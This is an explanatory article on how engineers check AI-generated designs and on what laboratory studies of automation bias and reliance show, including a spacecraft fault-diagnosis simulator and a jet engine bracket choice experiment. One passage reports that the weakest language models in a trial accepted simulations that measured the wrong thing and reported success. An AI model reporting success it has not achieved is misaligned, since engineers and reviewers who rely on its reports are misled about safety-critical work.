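# Human checking of AI design recommendations in engineering: what laboratory studies show about real workplaces

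## Checking an AI design recommendation: the task and the terms

Engineers increasingly receive designs, calculations and choices from software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). An AI design recommendation is any of these outputs that a person may accept, change or reject, such as a whole part, a wall thickness, a stress figure or a choice between two alloys. Checking is anything the person does to find out whether the recommendation is right, from glancing at a number to redoing the analysis. Checking matters a great deal in safety-critical work, where a bad part can kill people.

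Even a small aluminium bracket gives a checker many things to examine. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) describes the design of one at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket holds a 1.35 kg assembly that steers light towards the instruments. Two experts, a designer and a stress analyst, spent two days on the bracket and went through four versions. An engineer also gave the problem to a generative design tool, software that produces many candidate designs from loads, limits and goals set by the user. The engineer spent about 30 minutes entering the requirements, and the software took about an hour to produce designs that a workshop could make.

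### From the brief to the signature

The brief fixed the bolt holes at both ends of the bracket and required the bracket to stay clear of the light paths. The bracket had to survive the jolt of the parachute opening, specified as 10 times gravity (10 g) vertically and 3 g sideways. Its lowest natural frequency had to stay above 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooler would not set it vibrating. Its mass was to be about 0.2 kg.

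The first things to check are the loads. Ten g on 1.35 kg is a force of about 132 newtons. If the engineer types 1 g by mistake, the stresses from that load come out ten times too low, because stress is proportional to load in a linear analysis. A bracket with a true factor of safety (strength divided by stress) of 0.8 then appears to have a comfortable 8. The tool's own follow-up analysis will not reveal the mistake. According to *Set up a Static Stress analysis of a generative design outcome*, Autodesk's help page for the current version of the software, the automatic stress study of a finished design reuses the loads, constraints and materials from the generative study. Autodesk advises users to review these settings before they solve, but to catch the error, someone has to compare the settings with the brief. A very careful checker would also ask where the 10 g came from.

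The shape has to be checked differently. The engineer marks regions that the tool must keep, such as the bolt holes, and regions that it must avoid. If the engineer does not mark one of the light paths as a region to avoid, the software can run a strut across the beam, and the part will still be stiff and strong. A smaller problem is that Autodesk lets just under 1% of a design violate the factor of safety while the software is generating it, and leaves the user to find and thicken those spots afterwards.

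Finite element analysis, a computer method that divides a part into small pieces to estimate its stresses and deformation, carries a subtler hazard, because the result depends partly on the size of the pieces. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, analysed an aluminium wing spar, the main beam of a wing, whose geometry an AI model had programmed. The governing stress in the spar's flange was 182.6 megapascals with medium-sized pieces and 246.5 with fine ones. The alloy yields at 469 megapascals, so anyone comparing these numbers would have passed the part. But Tan had set a rule beforehand that the stress must change by no more than 5% between the two runs. It changed by 26%, so the decision was left to an engineer. The rule allowed for a local stress peak at the clamped end of the spar, but not for the one that caused the problem, which was at the other end, where the load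 is applied.

The engineer next checks the drawing, or the model file if the workshop makes parts directly from the computer model, as at Goddard. Comparing it with the brief may reveal the wrong alloy or a tolerance that a metal printer cannot hold. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, give the example of a vehicle frame that closely matches a reference shape but has a mounting tab with bolt holes a millimetre out of place. A stress plot would not necessarily reveal that error either.

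An independent reviewer, meaning an engineer who did not produce the design, can bring in information that the tool never had. Rustell (2026), in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, imagines an AI-generated retaining wall that passes every code check. The reviewer looks at the site photographs, dislikes the ground and asks for more boreholes, which reveal water that the original survey had missed. Rustell runs an AI company and wrote the story to make a point, so it is not evidence of how often reviewers do this. Tan describes how review can fail when reviewers look only at what the automatic checks leave to them, because anything assigned to neither goes unexamined. For the bracket, software might check strength and mass while the reviewer checks ease of manufacture, and nobody checks the light path.

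McClelland expects the generative process to produce fewer mistakes because it removes hand-overs between designer, analyst and workshop. That may be right, but each hand-over also gives a second person a chance to look at the part, and McClelland's paper reports no error counts with or without hand-overs.

Engineers then test the hardware. NASA shook three of the brackets, and their lowest frequencies came within 3% of the predictions. Under static load, the parts generally failed at loads more than 200% above those predicted. The analysis had ranked the printed brackets as stronger than the machined one, but the machined one proved significantly stronger. Only this check does not depend on the computer model, but it does depend on the brief. If the test engineer takes the loads from the same mistaken document, the bracket passes despite the error.

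Someone has to sign the final design. For buildings and bridges in the United States, this is the engineer of record, the licensed engineer who takes legal responsibility for the design. Other industries give a comparable power to a chief engineer or a certifying authority, and the legal duties vary. The engineer of record need not repeat the whole analysis, but relies on other people's checking and does enough personally to judge whether theirs was sound. According to Tan, a proper release of AI-drafted work would have to record who accepted it and with what authority, what the AI contributed, what evidence the person consulted, and why they accepted it. Tan stresses that even a complete record of this kind establishes who made the decision but not whether it was correct.

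Prevatt (2026) argues in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* that engineers face a longer-term problem because they keep the responsibility for public safety while the routine work that teaches them judgement goes to software or is split into small tasks. Prevatt, a professor of structural engineering, bases this argument on experience and offers no measurements.

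### What each kind of tool leaves to check

How much of this work falls to people depends on the tool. Generative design tools are optimisers. They search for the shape that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. They are now ordinary commercial products, and *Why More Engineers Are Using Simulation Earlier in Product Development* (Byrne, 2026) lists generative design among the current functions of Autodesk's Fusion software. People still have to state the problem and deal with everything the goal does not cover.

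Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, ran an established industrial optimiser called Tosca on a stent, the small metal tube that holds an artery open. Tosca steadily reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it was free to move, by 39%. An engineer who watched only that target would have missed the strain building up in neighbouring patches that the set-up held fixed. At the worst spot, the strain reached about 2.7 times the highest value in the material data.

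Other tools predict how a given shape will perform rather than proposing one. *2026 R1* (Tolchinsky, 2026) presents the current versions of SimAI, a product of the simulation company Ansys that trains on a firm's past simulations. It produces a result in seconds, while a full simulation takes hours or days. *ML-Enhanced Computer-Aided Engineering in the Cloud*, in the trade magazine Machine Design, calls any such model "an approximation of an approximation", because it approximates a solver that itself only approximates physics.

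A checker cannot follow the reasoning behind a prediction of this kind, because there are no intermediate steps to read, but can compare predictions with full solutions. *The norm, not the labels* (2026), a study of models that predict stress, concludes that accuracy on a family of parts has to be established on solved cases from that same family. If a model was trained on flat, ribbed brackets, an engineer therefore has no grounds to trust its predictions for branching brackets until someone has run the full analysis on several branching ones. Ansys attaches a confidence level to each SimAI result to show whether the design is too far from the training data. This helps, but the engineer then has to trust or test the confidence level too.

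Language-model assistants and agents are the newest kind. An assistant carries out typed requests. Krenisky (2026), in *Autodesk Assistant Enters a New Era*, describes one inside Fusion that can create a box of given dimensions or round off its sharp edges, and the user sees each result on the screen. An agent carries out many such steps in sequence. Starostina and colleagues gave the stent to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which could change about 1,650 values of the design and run up to 15 simulations. It lowered the chosen measure of strain by 32%, while Tosca lowered it by 10% from the same starting design.

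The researchers wrote the simulation set-up themselves rather than leaving it to the agent, because language models sometimes got it wrong in a separate trial. In that trial, six models wrote the set-up for a simple bar with a known best design. Five usually produced one that worked. The weakest models, however, accepted simulations that ran without trouble but measured the wrong thing, and then reported success.

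Agents can also set part of the design brief themselves. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), a system of several agents received a picture of an L-shaped bracket, took it for a domestic shelf support and adopted a design load of 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kg, based on typical household practice. That guess may well be sensible, but it can't be compared with a written requirement, as the engineer's load at Goddard could. The load is itself an AI design recommendation, so a checker needs to assess it before checking the stresses.

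### Words for the ways it goes wrong

Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, as when the engineer releases the bracket that the software analysed at 1 g. Under-reliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right and better than one's own choice. An engineer at Goddard would have under-relied by rejecting the generated bracket for its odd organic shape and going back to ribbed plates. McClelland puts the machined version of the generated design at 740 hertz per kilogram, a measure of stiffness for weight, and the experts' third version at 240. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, uses a wider definition that counts any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Under the narrower definition, an engineer who turns down a sound bracket for an equally sound one has not under-relied.

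Both terms describe how a decision turned out, whereas automation bias is a person's tendency to let an automated system's output replace their own search for evidence. An engineer who normally estimates the bending stress by hand, but skips the estimate because the software has marked the bracket as compliant, shows automation bias even if the bracket is good. An engineer who spends an hour on the bracket and still misses the fault has over-relied on the tool without showing automation bias. These engineers need different help, because the first did not check the bracket and the second checked it but could not see the fault.

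Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system. NASA would have made one if it had picked a printed bracket because the software ranked it as the strongest. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the stress study cannot detect that a strut crosses the light beam, so it gives no warning, and the engineer assumes the design has no problem.

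*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes both kinds of mistake to automation bias when the aid is imperfect. It also covers complacency, in which people pay less attention to the automated task when other work competes for their attention. The reviewed studies found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. All of these studies predate the tools described above.

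### Why acceptance proves little

Suppose a tool proposes 100 brackets, of which 95 are sound. One engineer accepts all 100 without opening a file. Another examines each bracket, accepts the 95 sound ones and rejects the other five. The engineer who checked nothing was still right 95% of the time, and their decisions differ only on the five faulty brackets. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about research, that agreement with an accurate system may be mere compliance. They therefore excluded from their review studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. It is even harder to tell who has checked in a design office, because nobody knows at the time which brackets are faulty. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting known errors.

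Arrangements for human oversight, from a second engineer's review to the signature of the engineer of record, assume that the checker catches errors. There is little direct evidence for that assumption from experienced people at work. Twenty of the 22 experiments that met Raees and Papangelis's criteria used novices. In engineering design, too, the measurements come mostly from short studies, largely with students, who carry no legal responsibility for the part and will never see it built. External validity is the extent to which such results hold for other people, tasks and settings. A practising engineer may catch more errors than a student because they have seen brackets fail, or fewer because they have already reviewed dozens of sound recommendations that week and are working to a deadline.

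## How experiments measure whether people check

Researchers need a task with a known answer so that they can plant errors in the AI's advice. They then have to record what people do with the advice, which is hard because the easiest things to count reveal little about whether people checked it.

### Planting an error

A hypothetical experiment uses 100 pairs of brackets. The researchers run a full stress analysis on every bracket to find which one in each pair is stronger, and they count that answer as correct. This is called the ground truth, and its accuracy depends on the analysis. If two brackets differ by a few per cent, a finer model might reverse their order, so the researchers will probably leave out the close pairs, which makes the task easier than many real decisions.

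Next they prepare the advice so that the software recommends the stronger bracket for 80 pairs and the weaker one for the other 20. The error prevalence, the share of recommendations that are wrong, is then 20%, which is probably far higher than in a design office. Participants accept or reject each recommendation. The most important result for safety is the miss rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a participant accepts. Someone who accepts five of the 20 wrong recommendations has a miss rate of 25%.

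Some researchers script the AI's errors, while others let a real AI system make its own. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of both kinds in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. In one, the researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's answers. In another, members of the public used a language model as a medical assistant and had to cope with whatever mistakes it made. Scripted errors give every participant the same test. Natural errors are more realistic, but participants may face quite different errors or none at all.

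Many engineering tasks have no single right answer, so somebody has to judge the results. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT. Three researchers reviewed all 60 sessions, marked the faults in the charts and in ChatGPT's replies, and settled their disagreements by discussion. This method suits open-ended work, but it misses any fault that all three researchers overlook.

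### What agreement is worth

The simplest thing to record is how often people choose what the AI recommends. Suppose that the AI picks the better of two designs with probability *p*, and that a person who ignores the AI picks the better one with probability *a*. The two agree when both are right, which has probability *pa*, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong design to pick. So:

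agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the engineer 70%, an engineer who never looked at the advice would still agree with it on 62 pairs out of 100 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62). If both are right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82. Good engineers and good software can agree this often without any influence because they are judging the same brackets.

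The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If both tend to misjudge the same brackets, they will agree even more often without the AI influencing the person. Such agreement would usually be less common with more than two designs to choose from, since two wrong choices could then differ.

How often people agree with the AI also doesn't show how well they use its advice. The table compares three invented engineers who each work through the same 100 pairs with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Without the AI, the first two would each be right 70% of the time.

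| Engineer | Agrees with the AI | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 62% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the AI on half the pairs, picked at random | 81% | 85% | 35% | 75% |
| Checks the advice and usually spots the errors | 81% | 95% | 75% | 91% |

The random follower and the careful checker agree with the AI equally often, but the follower accepts 65% of the wrong recommendations and the checker accepts 25%. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The follower scores five points higher than the engineer who ignores the AI, even though the follower's miss rate is more than double that engineer's 30%. To detect this, researchers have to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

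*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. Compared with working unaided, they were more accurate when the decision aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Why the comparison needs people without the AI

The invented example gives the engineers' unaided accuracy. In a real experiment nobody knows it, and a miss rate is hard to interpret without it. If people accept 40% of the weak brackets that the AI recommends, the advice may have misled them, or they may be unable to tell that those brackets are weak even without the advice.

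One remedy is a control group, which does the same task without the AI. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people with and without an automated aid on the same events. The comparison showed that the omission errors resulted from having the aid rather than from general carelessness. It also showed that the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

The other remedy is to record the person's first answer before showing the advice. In the example, an engineer who is right 70% of the time would at first disagree with the AI on 38 pairs. The AI is right on 24 of these and the engineer on 14. Ideally the engineer would switch on the 24 and keep the first answer on the 14. An engineer who switches on half of each group gains 12 right answers and loses seven. The seven losses are over-reliance, and the 12 correct recommendations that the engineer still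 rejects are under-reliance.

Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation requires fewer participants, because each one serves as their own control, but it changes the situation. Lee and colleagues mention that some researchers deliberately make people reason before they see a recommendation, to encourage scrutiny. A participant who has already committed to an answer may therefore check more carefully than an engineer who opens a file and finds the finished bracket in it. Counting changes of mind also gives no information about the six pairs on which the engineer and the AI both start out wrong. The choice of comparison affects how to interpret any such result, including those from engineers who chose between jet engine brackets with AI advice.

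### Watching the checking itself

Even a good measure of accuracy doesn't show how people reached their decisions. Someone may reject a weak bracket after an hour's analysis or because they dislike the software. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source, successfully or not) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers mostly infer whether people checked from the decisions they then made.

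Experiments can observe checking more directly in several ways. A computer can easily time each decision, but a long pause may reflect care, confusion or a phone call. It can also log which files, readings or web pages a person opens. This is a much closer measure of checking, provided that the information stays hidden until the person opens it. In an office where the brief lies open on the desk, a person could catch an error by glancing at it, and a log of clicks would miss that check.

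When information is always in view, experiments can use eye tracking, in which a camera follows where the person is looking. But people can look at something without noticing it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made mistakes about the mode.

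Researchers can also ask participants to think aloud as they work. This can capture remarks that logs would miss, such as an engineer saying that a rib looks thin but the software has passed it. But talking takes attention, and people who have to justify each step to a listener may check more than they would in silence. Lee and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping the conversation logs and recordings and interviewing participants at the end, although those interviews relied on participants' memory.

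### A spacecraft with a faulty adviser

Some of the most detailed measurements of checking come from a simulated process plant at the Berlin Institute of Technology. The participants in the experiments below, mostly or entirely engineering students, diagnosed faults and did not design anything. But their position was much like that of an engineer reviewing an AI-generated bracket design, because a program proposed an answer and they could see the evidence for or against it with a few clicks.

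The plant is a spacecraft's life-support system, which runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. An alarm then comes on, a diagnostic aid names a cause, and the operator has to send the right repair order. To check the diagnosis, the operator clicks on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. Throughout, the operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that pops up at random.

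The researchers determined in advance which readings a person needs to confirm or refute each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, moderately difficult ones require three or four, and the hardest require two readings and two trial adjustments to the system. A person's checking score is the share of these steps they complete before sending the repair order. If someone had typed 1 g instead of 10 g for the Goddard bracket, a comparable score would count two steps, checking the load in the brief and checking the load in the software settings. An engineer who opened only the settings would score 50%.

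Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this method in 2008, in an experiment with 24 participants. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that those who did had generally checked too little. This fits the theory that people miss errors because they don't check.

The 2012 paper complicates the theory. In the first of its two experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and tested their knowledge of the faults. Fourteen then worked without the aid throughout, while the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The simplest version only named the fault, and the most automated also carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. The researchers told these 42 students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth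 incorrectly.

Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid followed its wrong diagnosis, and the version of the aid they had made no significant difference. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. Fourteen people make only a rough baseline, but the difference is large. Across all 19 faults, students with the aid still did better, diagnosing roughly 98% correctly compared with 91% for those without it, so the overall score alone would not have revealed the problem.

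While the aid was working properly, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it. An auditor with only the log would have concluded that those 11 had checked fully.

The students who caught the error spent more time than usual on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it went through these readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed the error had kept checking out of routine without taking in what they saw, which they call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

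They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had already described in *Misuse of automation*. This time the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the information they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, though the reading on their screen had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the data contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain the decision to follow it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, four failed the same memory test,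 so the questions were not too hard. The numbers are too small to show how often people open the right information without taking it in, but two different measurements suggest that it happens.

The checking score also has a weakness. As the first experiment went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, and in this experiment it was, because every fault came from a list of nine. But designs can go wrong in ways nobody has listed, so an engineer who learns to open only the strictly necessary files may never come across the strut that blocks the light path.

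### What a failure in training teaches

The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail helps people catch a later error. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, two of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, the students who had seen an early failure also opened 97.4% of the readings they needed while the aid was working properly, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take significantly longer, so measuring time alone would not have revealed this effect. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference.

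Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had already found that people who experienced failures of the aid during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. But the lesson appears to be quite narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training and raised no alarm. The others heard that it might fail but never saw it do so.

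When the aid failed to report a fault during the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The two groups did about equally well when the aid missed another fault later, so experiencing one failure during the test had about the same effect as experiencing failures in training. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. They had learned to doubt the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis. Similarly, an engineer who has seen a generative design tool produce shapes that can't be manufactured might inspect every shape but still accept the stress figures, though these experiments didn't test that.

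Among people who had not already experienced a wrong diagnosis, the share who followed one ranged from about 20% to 74% in these studies, even though the studies came from one laboratory and used nearly the same task. In the study with the highest figure, students had opened only 60% of the relevant readings on earlier faults. The 2012 experiment with the lowest figure admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute practical test. Either difference might matter, but the researchers did not compare them directly. Any one of these rates would be an unreliable estimate of how often engineers miss a wrong diagnosis.

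*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 2012 result is more hopeful but does not quite contradict this. Two of the students who had seen the aid fail followed it again, and the others had seen its early failure at most about two hours before. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits develop over months and years at work.

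### Asking people whether they checked

Questionnaires are easier to use than these methods, and researchers use them constantly, but what people report can differ from what they do. In the second spacecraft experiment, students who met an early failure said that they trusted the aid much less. Their trust ratings gradually rose again over the next 20 correct diagnoses, which would suggest that they checked less, but their checking stayed almost complete throughout.

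Confidence is no better a guide to whether people check. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German technical university over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

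On the hardest problems, only 47.8% of answers were correct, but people's belief that their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher, at about 82%. Their confidence that they could prove it was 13.8 points lower than that belief, but still about 20 points above the accuracy of the answers. A manager who asked these people whether they could verify their results would have received far too reassuring an answer.

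The study has serious limits. It had no control group, and its participants were volunteers at one institution. Only those who had used ChatGPT rated its solution, so the confidence and accuracy figures may not come from exactly the same people. Hümmer and colleagues recorded how sure people were that they could prove an answer, but did not observe whether anyone tried. The figures are a good reason to distrust reported confidence, but they do not show how much people checked.

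Answers to repeated questions can also be hard to interpret. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether the AI had been right, then reported how likely it was to be right in future. Yet 67.3% of the reports did not change. A person who gave the same answer again may have learned nothing, changed their mind too little to bother moving the slider, or grown tired of the question. Biswas and colleagues stress that the reports alone are not enough to tell which.

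Satisfaction can even be higher when decisions are worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe a car-shopping experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Self-reports are more useful when researchers can compare them with a record of what happened. The students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow were presumably sincere, and could truthfully have said yes if asked only whether they had checked. The researchers found the mistake because they asked about particular readings within moments of the decision and could compare the answers with a log.

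## Experiments in which engineers choose between designs with AI advice

In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked 90 people to choose the better of two jet engine brackets while a computer model suggested one of them. They concluded that people used the suggestions too little when one bracket was clearly better. But their figures are at least as consistent with most participants simply judging the brackets for themselves.

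### Thirty pairs of brackets

The brackets support a jet engine while a crew moves it, and they stay on the engine in flight. The designs came from a public contest in which General Electric asked engineers to balance weight against strength. A published dataset gives the mass and deflection of 381 entries, where deflection is the furthest a bracket moves under any of four loads.

Of the 90 participants, 82 were students, five were working professionals, one had recently graduated and two did not say. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics, but Nandy and colleagues note that they lacked experience designing jet engine parts. Each received $10 for about half an hour's work.

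For every pair, participants could rotate the two brackets on screen, see how each deformed under the worst load and compare their properties on a graph. The first experiment, in 2021, had 33 participants and two objectives, low mass and low deflection. The second, in 2023, had 57 participants and added a third objective, short manufacturing time on a metal printer. About half of these participants also saw an example meant to explain the suggestion.

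The researchers scripted the suggestions after ranking all the brackets. They suggested the higher-ranked bracket in 15 pairs and the lower-ranked one in six. In the other nine pairs the brackets tied, and the researchers suggested one at random. The suggestions were right in 71% of the 21 pairs that had a better bracket. The researchers told participants that the suggestions came from an optimisation model trained on many designs and might not always be right.

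The table gives the median results.

| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested bracket (21 pairs with a better one) | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Chose the better bracket when the model was right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket when the model was wrong | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Chose the suggested bracket (nine level pairs) | 78% | 45% | 44% |

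The typical participant in the first experiment accepted one of the six wrong suggestions, a miss rate of 17%. In the second, the typical participant accepted two of the six without an example and one with an example. Participants' median estimate afterwards of how often the model had been right was 70%, or 60% among those who had seen examples, so people judged the model's accuracy rather well.

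### Did participants underuse the advice?

The agreement rates of 57% and 62% were significantly lower, statistically, than the 71% of suggestions that were right. Nandy and colleagues took this as a sign that participants underused the advice. They related it to the reluctance to take advice from algorithms, called algorithm aversion, that researchers have found in some other fields.

An agreement rate below 71% shows that participants made some mistakes, but it does not show that they resisted the model's advice. The model suggested the better bracket 71% of the time, so a participant who always chose the better bracket would agree with it at that rate. A participant who followed every suggestion would agree 100% of the time.

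The agreement formula gives a fairer comparison. At the median accuracy of 76%, a participant who ignored the suggestions would agree with the model on 61% of the pairs (0.71 × 0.76 + 0.29 × 0.24 = 0.61). The observed rates lie on either side of this figure. Agreement drops below 71% because someone who errs on 24% of pairs, whatever the model suggests, will reject three or four of the 15 right suggestions but accept only one or two of the six wrong ones.

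The accuracy figures allow a second test. Suppose that an engineer blindly follows the model on a share *f* of the pairs and judges the others alone, with a probability *a* of being right. Then:

accuracy when the model is right = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*

accuracy when the model is wrong = (1 − *f*)*a*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f*, the share of pairs on which the engineer followed blindly. Using the medians, *f* is −10% in the first experiment and, in the second, +9% without an example and −10% with one. A share cannot be negative. Participants may have leaned slightly against the model, but the figures could also vary this much by chance, since one pair out of six is 17 percentage points.

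The six wrong suggestions may also have fallen on easier pairs. Nandy and colleagues did not vary across participants whether the suggestion for a given pair was right or wrong, and they list this among the study's limits. In the first experiment, accuracy under right and wrong advice differed significantly when the researchers compared each person's totals, but not when they allowed for some pairs being harder than others. In the corresponding analysis, whether people chose the suggested bracket depended more on the pair than on the person.

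The published figures cannot show whether the suggestions changed how often participants were right, because every group saw them. Nandy and colleagues state that they did not assess how participants would have performed without suggestions. They also did not record a first choice before showing the suggestion. Participants might have been right 76% of the time anyway and ignored the model, or they might have managed only, say, 70% alone and looked harder at both brackets because they saw a suggestion.

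Participants rejected about four of the 15 suggestions that the researchers scored as right, which is under-reliance when judged by outcome. But accepting every suggestion would have lowered the typical participant's score, from the median of 76% to 71%. To benefit from the model, participants needed to recognise when its suggestion was likely to be better than their own judgement.

Some participants seem to have used the advice selectively, rather than avoiding it or trusting it blindly. One of the most accurate participants in the first experiment worked out the trade-off from the graph and considered the suggestion only when the points were too close or the graph was unclear. Another, who scored 90% with three objectives, looked for two properties that were about equal and chose by the third. If all three differed widely, this participant looked at the suggestion and followed it if it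 made sense. Both participants described their methods from memory.

### When neither bracket ranks higher

The clearest evidence that the suggestions influenced participants comes from the nine pairs in the first experiment in which both brackets were equally good. Participants typically chose the suggested bracket in seven of these pairs (78%), while the researchers expected 50% because they had picked the suggestions at random. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, though accepting one of two equally good brackets is not an error in itself. It would be an error if an engineer took the suggestion as evidence that the bracket was better and stopped looking for other reasons to choose.

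The effect disappeared when there were three objectives. Nandy and colleagues suggest that people who had only mass and deflection to compare used the AI's suggestion to break the tie, whereas manufacturing time gave the later participants another reason to prefer one bracket. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different sets of brackets and took place two years apart, so the extra objective may not explain the difference.

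There is some doubt about whether the 78% reflects the model's influence. Two brackets that rank equally can be very different, for example one light and flexible, the other heavy and stiff, and most people may prefer the same one. The researchers seem to have suggested the same bracket of each pair to every participant. If people had a shared favourite in all nine pairs, suggestions picked at random would match at least seven of the favourites about 9% of the time. So luck could have produced a result like this without any influence from the model, although it is not the most likely explanation.

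The results for individual pairs are mixed evidence on whether the suggestions influenced participants' choices. Most participants chose the suggested bracket even when it deflected more than the other, so a simple preference for stiffness doesn't explain the 78%. But when the two brackets were almost identical in both mass and deflection, only about half of the participants chose the suggested one. The suggestion should have had the most influence on those pairs, because people had the least reason to prefer either bracket. Nandy and colleagues think that people relied on the model when the brackets differed widely and the trade-off was hard to judge. However, people without the model might have shared a preference on those same pairs.

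The example was meant to help people understand the suggestions. It was another bracket from the same rank as the suggested one, with a graph of its properties. The researchers found that it had no significant effect on which brackets people chose or how often they were right. When asked whether the examples helped, 15 participants said yes and 14 said no, and one complained that the example had little in common with the suggested bracket. That complaint is understandable, because brackets of the same rank can differ in shape, mass and stiffness. The example also didn't show how the model weighed one objective against another. With under 30 people in each group and six wrong suggestions, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit, and a more informative explanation might work better. The suggestion's position on the screen did have a detectable effect, as placing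 it on the left rather than the right roughly doubled the odds that people would choose it.

### What makes one bracket better

All the accuracy figures depend on the ranking, which Nandy and colleagues produced by a standard method called non-dominated sorting. One bracket dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The computer puts all the brackets that no other bracket dominates in the top layer, sets them aside, and repeats the process on the rest until every bracket has a layer. With two objectives, the 381 brackets fell into 21 layers. In any pair, the researchers counted the bracket from the higher layer as the better one.

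Three invented brackets show what can go wrong. Lower numbers are better for both mass and deflection.

| Bracket | Mass | Deflection | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 |

No design dominates A, because A is the lightest. No design dominates B either, because A is lighter but deflects twice as far. B dominates C because it is both lighter and stiffer, so C drops to the second layer. If a participant has to choose between A and C, A is the correct answer under the ranking. But C deflects only 6 where A deflects 10, so an engineer who needs a stiff bracket and can accept the extra weight would choose C, and the experiment would count that choice as an error.

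C ranks below A only because the dataset includes B, which this engineer never sees. Without B, A and C would share the top layer and the pair would have no right answer, even though neither bracket would have changed.

Nandy and colleagues kept the brackets at least four layers apart in every pair with a better answer. This excludes close calls, but the problem with A and C may still arise. Suppose the dataset also contains brackets with mass and deflection of (7, 7), (8, 8) and (9, 9). The (9, 9) bracket is in the fifth layer, four below A, but is still slightly stiffer than A.

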